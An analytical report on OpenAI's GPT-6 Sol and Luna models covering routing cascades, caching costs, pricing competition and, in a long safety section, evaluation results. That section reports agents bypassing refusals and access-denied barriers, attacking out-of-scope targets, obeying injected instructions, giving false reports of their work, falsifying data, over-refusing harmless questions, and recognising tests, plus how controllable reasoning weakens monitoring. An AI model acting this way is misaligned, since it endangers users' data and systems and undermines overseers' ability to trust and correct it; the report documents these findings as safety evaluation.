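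*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested a classifier that uses a model's activations, the internal numbers computed while it processes a question, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the classifier chose among small open models, including one at three effort settings. Its choices gave 94.1% accuracy for $0.43. A perfect router, which always picked the cheapest option that would succeed, would have reached 97.8% for $0.42. The classifier sent 39% of the problems to a specialist mathematics model, while the perfect router would have sent only 6% there. Developers can't use this method with Luna because the API doesn't expose its activations.

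The most detailed evidence on cascades comes from *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026). Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, factual recall and programming, using nine confidence scores to determine when to pass a question to another model. For the same budget, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

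This suggests that developers who want a cascade should try a pair, such as Luna and Sol, before trying all three tiers. The numbers may not carry over to GPT-6, because the pool included older models such as GPT-4o and the benchmarks consist of separate questions, not long agent jobs. The explanation for the result probably still applies. A low confidence score often means that a question is hard for every model, in which case the developer pays for a more expensive model that also gets it wrong. When Bouchard simulated accurate scores that reflected only the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks.

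The checker works better if it predicts how much the next model would improve the answer, rather than whether the current answer is right. Bouchard trained one score for each purpose, using the same information about the question and answer. The score trained to predict the difference between the two models gave gains that were 1.3 to 2.7 points larger on four benchmarks and about the same on the fifth.

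Elbakoury and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for classifiers. Two kinds of request might cost the same to upgrade, but the expensive model might raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the other. A rule that upgrades everything below 0.80 would upgrade only the first kind, for almost no benefit.

Recent designs combine prediction with checking. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a classifier can't switch models after seeing the answer, while an ordinary cascade has to try models in a fixed order. Its method decides after each answer whether to stop or try any of the remaining models. With OpenAI's tiers, this would let a system skip Sol and go from Luna to Astra when Luna's answer suggests that Sol would also fail.

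### When trying the cheap model first saves money

The break-even point for a two-model cascade follows from three costs. Let *c* be the cost of the cheap attempt, *k* the cost of checking it and *d* the cost of the expensive model. If the checker passes on a share *f* of the requests, the average cost per request is:

cascade cost = *c* + *k* + *f* × *d*

The alternative is to use the expensive model every time, at a cost of *d*. The cascade is cheaper when *c* + *k* + *f* × *d* < *d*, which rearranges to:

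*f* < 1 − (*c* + *k*) ÷ *d*

Elbakoury and colleagues give the same condition without the checking cost, stated as the share of answers that the checker accepts. With free checking and equal token use, OpenAI's prices give these limits:

| Cascade | Cheap cost ÷ expensive cost | Saves money if the share passed on is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, then Sol | 1/20 | 95% |
| Sol, then Astra | 1/5 | 80% |
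| Luna, then Astra | 1/100 | 99% |

Luna pays for itself if it succeeds in slightly more than one of every twenty attempts. Trying Sol before Astra saves money only if Sol's failure rate stays below a limit, which is stricter in practice. At max effort on Artificial Analysis's tests, a GPT-6 Sol task cost 32% as much as an Astra task, which lowers that limit from 80% to 68%.

Checking can change the result much more. Extracting 200 tokens of data from a 2,000-token invoice costs 0.03 cents on Luna and 0.6 cents on Sol, ignoring thinking tokens. If Luna also checks the result by rereading the invoice and giving a 20-token verdict, the limit falls from 95% to 91%. If Sol does the checking, the limit falls to 18%, because most of the cost of extraction comes from reading the invoice, which Sol must also do to check the result. A person paid $30 an hour who spends ten seconds on each invoice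 costs about 8 cents per invoice, fourteen times as much as extraction on Sol.

A Luna–Sol cascade therefore needs a cheap check. Ordinary software can confirm at almost no cost that an invoice's line items add up to its total, or that generated code passes its tests. There is no comparable check for whether a summary left out the most important point.

The rule covers only two models. With three, a model that seems too unreliable to be worth its price may still save money. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cascade whose models cost 1, 2 and 100 units per request. The checker accepts only 10% of the first model's answers, so under the rule, a developer would drop that model. But the second model's checker would reject its answers to that same 10% of requests and send them to the third model, so dropping the first model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units. A developer with three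 models needs to compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without each one.

### Why undetected errors usually matter more

Few developers would pass anywhere near 95% of Luna's work to Sol. Wrong answers that the check accepts are a bigger danger, because they save money on the model bill but cause losses elsewhere.

In this invented example, a company processes 1,000 of these invoices. Luna gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A free check rejects the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones, and the rejected invoices go to Sol. Sol would get 5% wrong if it processed all 1,000, but it gets 10% of the rejected ones wrong because they are harder than average.

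| | Sol alone | Cascade: check catches 70% of Luna's errors | Cascade: check catches 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices Sol processes | 1,000 | 180 | 230 |
| Model cost | $6.00 | $1.38 | $1.68 |
| Luna's undetected errors | – | 60 | 10 |
| Sol's errors | 50 | 18 | 23 |
| Total errors | 50 | 78 | 33 |

With the weaker check, the cascade saves $4.62 but produces 28 more errors, so it saves about 17 cents per extra error. If finding and correcting a wrong invoice costs the company more than that, which seems very likely, Sol alone is cheaper, even though the cascade passes on only 18% of invoices, far below the 95% limit.

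The stronger check costs 30 cents more in model fees and removes 45 errors. It also makes the cascade more accurate than Sol alone, because Luna gets some invoices right that Sol would get wrong. A good checker can therefore improve accuracy as well as save money.

Format checks are usually the weaker kind. Elbakoury and colleagues, who also use invoices as an example, note that software can confirm that every field is present, the date is valid and the amount is a number, even if the account number is wrong. They recommend measuring the error rate among accepted answers and, where possible, comparing the extracted values with the source.

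An average error rate can also hide a cluster of serious errors. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but always fails on one type of question about drug interactions. It would meet a 99% target but be useless, or dangerous, for everyone who asked that type of question. The safest remedy is a fixed rule that sends all such questions to the stronger model, however easy they look.

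### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

Moving a long conversation to a cheaper model can raise the bill at first, because the new model can't use the old one's cache. OpenAI says that any change of model, including one made by a router, causes a cache miss.

Suppose an agent has built up a 200,000-token conversation on Astra. For the next call, reading it from Astra's cache costs 20 cents. Reading it uncached on GPT-6 Sol costs 40 cents, or 50 cents if OpenAI also caches it for later calls. Reading it from Sol's cache then costs 4 cents per call. The table adds up these costs, leaving out new input and output.

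| Calls | Stay on Astra | Switch to GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.54 |
| 3 | $0.60 | $0.58 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $0.86 |

Counting only input, the switch saves money only from the third call. A router that sends single easy steps to Sol and returns to Astra each time would therefore cost more in input than staying on Astra. But Sol's output tokens cost $40 less per million than Astra's, so the switch saves money on the first call if that call produces more than 7,500 tokens.

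Switching to Luna avoids this problem because writing the 200,000 tokens to its cache costs 2.5 cents, less than reading them once from the cache on Sol or Astra. A cache write costs 12.5 times as much as a cached read on the same model, so switching saves money on the first call only if the new model's input price is less than 1/12.5 of the old one's. Luna's price is low enough, at a twentieth of Sol's, but Sol's is a fifth of Astra's, so switching from Astra to Sol costs more on the first call.

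Moving up from Sol to Astra is more expensive, because writing the same conversation to Astra's cache costs $2.50, compared with 4 cents for another cached read on Sol. Returning to Astra after the original cache has expired, which can happen after 30 minutes without use, costs another $2.50. A developer who expects to need Astra should therefore switch early, while the conversation is short.

Using sub-agents avoids much of this cost. If Astra sends a Luna or Sol sub-agent a 2,000-token description of the task and gets back a short result, the 200,000-token conversation stays in Astra's cache and the cheaper model doesn't have to process it. The saving is lost if the sub-agent has to gather all the information already in Astra's conversation again.

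### Changing the effort setting instead

Lowering the reasoning effort is often simpler than changing models. On GPT-6 models, developers can lower it during a conversation without losing the cache. OpenAI advises raising effort only for work such as complex analysis, debugging and in-depth research, according to IT之家.

Based on Artificial Analysis's September tests, lowering the effort setting could save about as much as moving between Astra and Sol. Astra at low effort cost less per task than GPT-6 Sol at max, so a developer using Sol at max should test both Astra at low effort and Sol at a lower setting.

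Lowering effort saves less when most of the cost comes from input. Input accounts for two-thirds of Sol's bill for the invoice, so even an answer with no output tokens would save only a third, while switching to Luna would save 95%. Lowering effort saves the most on short questions that take a lot of reasoning.

Another option is to run Luna at high effort. It can use ten times as many tokens as GPT-6 Sol and still cost half as much. But it may take longer to answer, and more thinking won't help if Luna lacks the necessary knowledge.

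In the GSM8K experiment, the perfect router gave 92% of the problems to one model at low effort. For easy questions like these, finding the right setting for a single model may provide most of the benefit of a routing system.

### Where this left Terra

Effort settings also make the boundaries between tiers less clear. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) showed that every setting of Terra was worse value than some setting of Luna or Sol, although OpenAI's documentation recommended Terra for balancing intelligence and cost.

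Later price changes made Terra's position worse. At the end of July, OpenAI cut Luna's price far more than Terra's, and after the September release Terra's tokens were no longer cheaper than those of the tier above it.

The July result may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Sol and Luna without a GPT-6 Terra, but OpenAI gave no reason. It had said in June that each tier could advance on its own schedule, so the new Terra may not have been ready. OpenAI brought the tier back in October with GPT-6.1 Terra, which Zapier lists at $1 for input and $5 for output, half of Sol's prices.

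OpenAI now recommends Terra for visual reasoning, precise computer use and natural writing. A developer who needs one of those strengths could reasonably choose it even if Luna or Sol offered a better average score for the money.

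## Safety and alignment tests of the two models

Companies that move work from Astra to a cheaper model need it to stay within its instructions without close supervision. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Sol keeps some of Astra's safety gains and loses others. When a command is refused, Sol respects the refusal as reliably as Astra, and it reports failed work far more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol. It improves much less at heeding warnings and resisting hidden instructions, and shows no measurable improvement in mental-health conversations. Luna does better than Sol on some of these tests, but it is the easiest of the three models to mislead with hidden instructions.

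In its launch post, OpenAI listed alignment among the advances that Sol and Luna share with Astra. Pogorelec reports that both models did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI chose challenging situations for these tests, including tasks meant to elicit dishonesty, so the failure rates below don't show how often the models fail in typical use.

OpenAI published the results in an appendix on Sol and Luna, which it added to the Astra system card on 22 September, and in a 7 October report on the Chat versions. For the Chat versions, OpenAI had updated the safety training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. The October figures below come from 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

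### Refused commands, decoys and warnings

Codex has a safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. OpenAI tests how an agent responds after Auto-review blocks a command. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it tries something similar or attempts to bypass the check.

Another test gives the agent extremely hard security exercises, with an easier decoy outside the assigned target. OpenAI designed the test after its earlier models, during a security evaluation, acted without authorisation against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

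OpenAI also tests unauthorised interaction between agents. An agent with a browsing task can find a simulated message board, where posts urge it to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. The table gives the September failure rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get past a refusal | 7.3% | 0% | 4.3% | below 4.3% | 0% |
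| Attacked the decoy | 59.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to contact other agents on the board | 84% | 26% | – | 0% | 27% |
| Took the improper action | 52% | 11% | – | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Luna sometimes tried to get past a refusal but never succeeded. GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on the first three rows. On the fourth, Sol followed the instructions in the posts in about one run in nine, while Astra never did.

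Sol improved least on the warnings test, which checks whether an agent respects a barrier in its working environment, such as an "access denied" error. In October, according to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol got round the barrier in 28% of runs at max effort, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did so in 15.9%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The September appendix also describes a modest improvement for Sol and a much larger one for Luna.

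Astra's failure rate was 19% when OpenAI first published this test, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was 64% on that version, so the October percentages aren't directly comparable. As a rough comparison, Astra's failure rate was 70% lower than its predecessor's, GPT-6 Luna's was 41% lower and GPT-6 Sol's was only 18% lower.

Most of these barriers are low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that would plausibly stop many of the attempts. It also noted in October that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and sometimes misclassify a test's barrier as a prompt injection (a malicious instruction planted in material the model reads). A model trained to ignore planted instructions might then ignore a genuine warning, which could account for some of Sol's failures. Even so, developers should enforce important limits through access permissions rather than rely on Sol to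 stop at an error message.

### Telling the user what went wrong

GPT-6 Sol improved most on honesty about its own work. One of OpenAI's tests counts misleading statements in an agent's final report on a coding task, such as a false claim to have run checks. At max effort in September, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna made them more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

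In another test, the model gets a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its answer doesn't acknowledge the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI had reported a fourfold advantage for Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding test and a tenfold advantage on the search test. GPT-6 Sol's larger ratios suggest that it kept most or all of Astra's gain, but they don't show that it is more honest than Astra, because OpenAI updated both tests in between.

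The October update added a test of whether an agent tells the user about an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a coding task. Both new models reportedly left the obstacle out of their final answers much less often than their predecessors did. Both also improved by a statistically significant margin on the broken-search test.

This matters for cascades, because a cheap model's false report of success may get past the checker.

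OpenAI ran the September honesty tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage deception. Developers who use the API write their own instructions, so their agents may behave more like the models in these tests than Codex does. Asking the model to list anything it couldn't do or verify is an easy precaution.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

Prompt injection is a particular risk for agents because they read material from strangers. For example, a web page might contain instructions to forward the user's files. OpenAI tests for this risk with an automated attacker and reports the share of attacks the model resists. The table combines the September results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with the October results for the cheaper GPT-6 models.

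| Model | Attacks resisted | Successful attacks per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 42 |

If the two sets of attacks were equally hard, hidden instructions worked about 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra, and 20 times as often on Luna. GPT-6 Sol was only slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in September that both cheaper models had improved substantially on their predecessors, so GPT-5.6 Luna presumably did worse than GPT-6 Luna.

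All four models resist most attacks, so their percentages look close together, but small differences matter because an attacker can plant many instructions and may need only one to work. If ten attempts were independent, at these rates at least one would succeed 35% of the time against Luna, 25% against Sol and 2% against Astra. These figures probably overstate the risk from repetition, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones.

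The cheaper models do much better when the user, rather than a web page, tries to override the developer's instructions. In October, Sol resisted 99.99% of these attempts, the same as Astra in September, and Luna resisted 99.79%. A developer worried mainly about customers persuading a support assistant to break its rules therefore gives up little protection by choosing Sol. The case for Astra is stronger when an agent browses the open web with access to private data.

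### Mental-health conversations

OpenAI tests the model on conversations involving mental health in general, self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. A simulated user talks with the model over many turns, in ways designed to draw out unsafe replies, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies.

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not show the same improvement in September. They performed about the same as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, with no statistically significant differences.

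The two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored lower than their predecessors on HealthBench. Adjusted for length, GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.3 for Astra. GPT-6 Luna scored 54.5, down from 55.8. OpenAI linked the drop to shorter answers, which left out details that earn marks. Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, a much bigger change than the "slightly shorter" style described at launch. On the version of the test for clinicians, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both scored 60.8, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and about five points above GPT-5.6 Luna.

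### Replaying real coding work

OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol in a deployment simulation based on 50,319 past Codex tasks from its own staff. This was the closest it came to measuring Sol in ordinary use. Another model simulated the tools, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

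GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,200 tasks. That is 36% fewer than the 66 GPT-5.6 Sol received. If the flags were independent, two models with the same underlying flag rate would differ this much only 2% or 3% of the time. In a similar simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer of these flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for GPT-6 Sol (0.083%) and GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) are close enough that the difference could be chance.

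Minor problems were much more common. The monitor flagged 14.8% of GPT-6 Sol's tasks at level 1 or 2, down from 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags are usually for an overconfident or exaggerated report. But flags for sending data where it shouldn't go increased, which is a reason to limit where an agent can send files.

The September appendix has no results for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI's test of office work, although companies are likely to delegate much of this work to them. The test uses realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions could lead to an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

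In the same test, OpenAI gave the models a policy that listed the actions for which they must stop and ask the user. With this policy, the rate fell to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Developers can write a similar policy for the newer models, though the benefit may differ.

### Luna's mixed record

Luna needs separate attention because companies will use it for the largest volumes of work, often with nobody reading the answers. Although it is cheaper than Sol, it ignored warnings less often, and it took no improper action in the message-board test.

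Luna's lower ability may explain part of its result. It found the message board in only 76% of runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI calculated the rates only from runs in which the model found the board, so Luna's rate of zero excludes the runs in which it didn't. But a model that explores less may also be less likely to reply.

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Luna's resistance to harmful requests might partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate ones too. GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.2% for Astra. These refusals are a nuisance at high volumes, but software can usually detect them and send the requests to Sol.

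Hidden instructions are a more serious problem because summarising and extracting information often means reading emails or documents from outside the company. A successful attack produces a wrong entry if Luna can only return a category or fill in fixed fields, but it can do much more harm if Luna can also send messages or change records. Developers can reduce the risk by giving Luna no tools when it reads untrusted material.

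There is also less evidence about Luna. OpenAI reported the Codex simulation only for Sol and left Luna out of its tests of how well monitoring works.

### Preparedness classification and safeguards

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs, based on how much the model's abilities could contribute to severe harm. It treated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the same classifications.

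Astra is in a higher class for cybersecurity than the cheaper Sol and Luna, whose lower ability makes them less dangerous in this respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On an internal test using recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time in September, Sol 5.5% and Luna never.

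OpenAI kept both cheaper models at High in October, although Luna's score on a test of finding flaws in browser software had risen from 34.2% in September to 48.5%.

OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, which it had adapted to each model's abilities. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop unauthorised activity. The September appendix lists no such addition for Sol or Luna. Customers who switch from Astra therefore appear to lose this monitoring as well as some of Astra's reliability.

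Sol's reasoning seems easier to monitor than Astra's. OpenAI measured how well each model can control the form and content of its written reasoning when asked. The better a model can do this, the less trustworthy its reasoning is as evidence of what it is doing. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Sol managed it in 23.2% of cases and Astra in 60.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1%, so Sol is still worse than its predecessor on this measure.

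The cheaper models were generally less resistant to misuse. In September, OpenAI tested the models without its production safeguards, trying to get them to help with five categories of harmful biological, violent and cyber requests. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the requests, depending on the category, Sol between 79.8% and 90.5%, and Luna between 73.0% and 89.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59.0%, but this comparison overstates the improvement because OpenAI had selected requests designed to defeat earlier models.

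On a separate set of severe biological requests, GPT-6 Sol's safety score was 0.998 in September and 0.980 in October. OpenAI may have run the October tests at the lowest reasoning settings, where most Chat use takes place, as it did for the August Chat models, so the lower score may not reflect a decline in safety. The October model still scored higher than its predecessor, which scored 0.954.

### Outside tests covered only Astra

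Every result above for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comes from OpenAI. The September appendix names no outside evaluator for either model, and 鲍 mentions none in October. Several organisations tested Astra, a larger related model, and their results give some indication of how far to trust OpenAI's tests of Sol and Luna.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, broadly confirmed the improvement in resisting hidden instructions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

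The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less favourable result. It turned off Astra's cyber safeguards and gave it difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks affected nothing outside the simulation.

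OpenAI's decoy test also used very hard security exercises, but it gave the opposite ranking. Astra made no attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in more than half the runs. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also made no attacks. AISI's result shows that a model that makes no attacks in OpenAI's test may still attack in a similar situation, so outside tests of the cheaper models would be valuable.

A model's awareness of being tested makes all these results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one exercise, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at xhigh effort, so Apollo didn't treat the low rate as strong evidence of good alignment. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, GPT-6 Sol showed such awareness in 4.8% of tasks, about half as often as Astra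 did. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of the models showed this awareness, GPT-6 Sol still had 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

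## Rival models and the replacement of GPT-6 Sol after a week

Anthropic made most of OpenAI's comparisons for GPT-6 Sol out of date shortly before the launch post appeared. OpenAI replaced the model seven days after launch, but in December 2026 it still charges $2 for input and $10 for output in the Sol tier.

### The order of events on 22 September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The Japanese news site Impress Watch published *Claude Opus 5.5登場 Fable 5.1並みの性能をOpus 5より40%安価に* (2026) at 17:16 UTC. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* is timestamped 18:00 UTC, and VentureBeat's article on OpenAI followed at 18:22. These times fit both Digital Matters' estimate of ninety minutes between the releases and the "around an hour" that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gives in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*.

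Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, presented OpenAI's release as a counter-move, but the timing does not establish that. Nobody can train and test two models, write a safety appendix and prepare an API in ninety minutes, so OpenAI must have had nearly everything ready. It may have brought the announcement forward when it learned of Anthropic's, or lowered the prices at the last moment, which would have been easy. It may also have picked the date weeks earlier.

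### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic charges $4 for input and $20 for output on Opus 5.5, 20% less than on Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 in most kinds of work, and typical workloads cost 40% less on it than on Opus 5. Fable 5.1 costs $10 for input and $50 for output, two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5.

The saving is larger than the price cut partly because Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic also cut the price of cached input from 50 to 20 cents. For the earlier agent job, with 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens, the new prices alone cut the bill from $3.15 to $2.16, or 31%. Opus 5.5 would then need to use only about 12% fewer tokens to reach Anthropic's 40%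 saving.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the 40% saving holds at the default effort setting, but Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at max effort. Comparisons with GPT-6 Sol therefore depend on the effort setting, as OpenAI's own comparisons do.

Opus 5.5 is clearly more capable than GPT-6 Sol. At max effort it scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time, while GPT-6 Sol scored 48. Opus 5.5 also led by about four points on GDP.pdf, the test of questions about long documents.

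Opus 5.5 achieved that lead at a cost of $5.98 per task on the index, 5.7 times GPT-6 Sol's $1.05, although its list prices are only twice as high. Most of the difference must come from token use. Artificial Analysis counted 260 million output tokens for Opus 5.5 across the index, against a median of 88 million for comparable models. At $20 per million, those tokens account for $5,200 of the run's $8,708 cost.

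GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points at $3.26 per task, five points above GPT-6 Sol and five below Opus 5.5. On these tests, it cost about $2.20 more per task than Sol and about $2.70 less than Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's examples show the kind of work a company might pay that much for. One early tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. In another trial, Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading times of every page in a web application, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved. Anthropic chose these examples, and they include no equivalent trial of GPT-6 Sol.

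Outside evaluators, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic reported its best result so far on an automated audit of behaviour in roughly 2,000 simulated situations, and said the model was much less likely than recent Claude models to overstep its limits.

### Prices across the market

The table shows selected prices on 22 September, in dollars per million tokens. All except Anthropic's price for Opus 5.5 are from the comparison in Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026).

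| Model | Company | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.3, "Contributor" rate | Meta | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, ordinary rate | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Grok 4.7, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 |
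| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |

Luna competes on price with the cheapest models from Meta, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Which of them is cheapest depends on the job. Luna costs less than Xiaomi's model when a job has more than 5.5 input tokens for every output token, as most extraction and summarising jobs do, but more when short questions need long answers. DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours, and Google's prices will double in January, so OpenAI's promise of permanent prices is of some value to companies planning a budget.

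Willison notes that two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Nano, had an output price of 40 cents, lower than Luna's, but he considers GPT-4.1 Nano far weaker than Luna.

List prices leave out cached input, which can change how the models rank by price for agents. The next table applies the cached prices in Willison's comparison to the same agent job, ignoring cache writes. It treats token counts as equal across models, though they differ in practice, partly because companies split text into tokens differently.

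| Model | Cached input price | Bill for the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $1.26 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.50 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $2.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $2.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $4.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $6.30 |

Grok 4.7 has a lower output price than GPT-6 Sol, but the job costs 27% more on Grok 4.7. Astra's input and output prices match Fable 5.1's, yet the same job costs 27% more on Astra. OpenAI's weak point in September was its flagship's price for cached input, which was four times Anthropic's.

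### Why the price fell

OpenAI credited better caching and inference but published no figures on the cost of running the models, so outsiders can judge that claim only from the pattern of prices.

Caching can't explain the whole price cut, because it saves work only on input. OpenAI also halved Sol's output price, and cut Luna's output price by more than its input price. Something else must explain the rest, whether cheaper inference, a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

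The summer's price cuts are the best evidence for cheaper inference. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July without releasing a new model, so a change in model size probably doesn't explain the cut. But a high margin in the launch price would explain it just as well as better engineering would.

The evidence that the models are smaller is also indirect, mainly the points GPT-6 Sol lost on long programming jobs and document questions. GPT-6.1 Sol weakens that case because it nearly matched Astra a week later at the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol. Either OpenAI could afford to sell a larger model at that price, or GPT-6 Sol's weaknesses came from its training rather than its size. In either case, the price is weak evidence of size.

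The case for competition rests on how closely the companies' prices followed one another:

- In August, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 and $10 permanent.
- On 21 August, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20.
- On 21 September, xAI released Grok 4.7 at $2 and $6, less than half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On 22 September, Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. An hour or so later, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet 5.

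Companies with different costs would be unlikely to arrive at the same round numbers twice based on costs alone, so they were almost certainly watching each other's price lists. The matching prices are good evidence that competition influenced OpenAI's prices, but they don't show that Opus 5.5 in particular was the cause. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7 were closer to GPT-6 Sol in price, and OpenAI had known Sonnet 5's price for weeks.

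Cheaper inference lets a company cut prices without losing money, and competition gives it a reason to do so rather than keep the saving as profit. Most likely, OpenAI's costs fell and competition determined how much of the saving reached customers, though model size remains unknown.

### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at DevDay, its annual developer conference. OpenAI kept the prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, but halved the price of cached input to 10 cents, 95% below the ordinary input price. Anthropic offered the same discount on Opus 5.5. The agent job costs $1.08 on GPT-6.1 Sol, 14% less than on GPT-6 Sol.

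The saving was larger on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.72 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort, 31% less than for GPT-6 Sol, and a score four points higher. The new price for cached input could explain the whole saving only if cached input had made up more than 60% of GPT-6 Sol's bill, compared with 29% in the agent job. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote 10% to 30% more output, which raised its cost. It very likely finished the tasks in fewer steps and so reprocessed its history less often, though a higher cache hit rate would have a similar effect.

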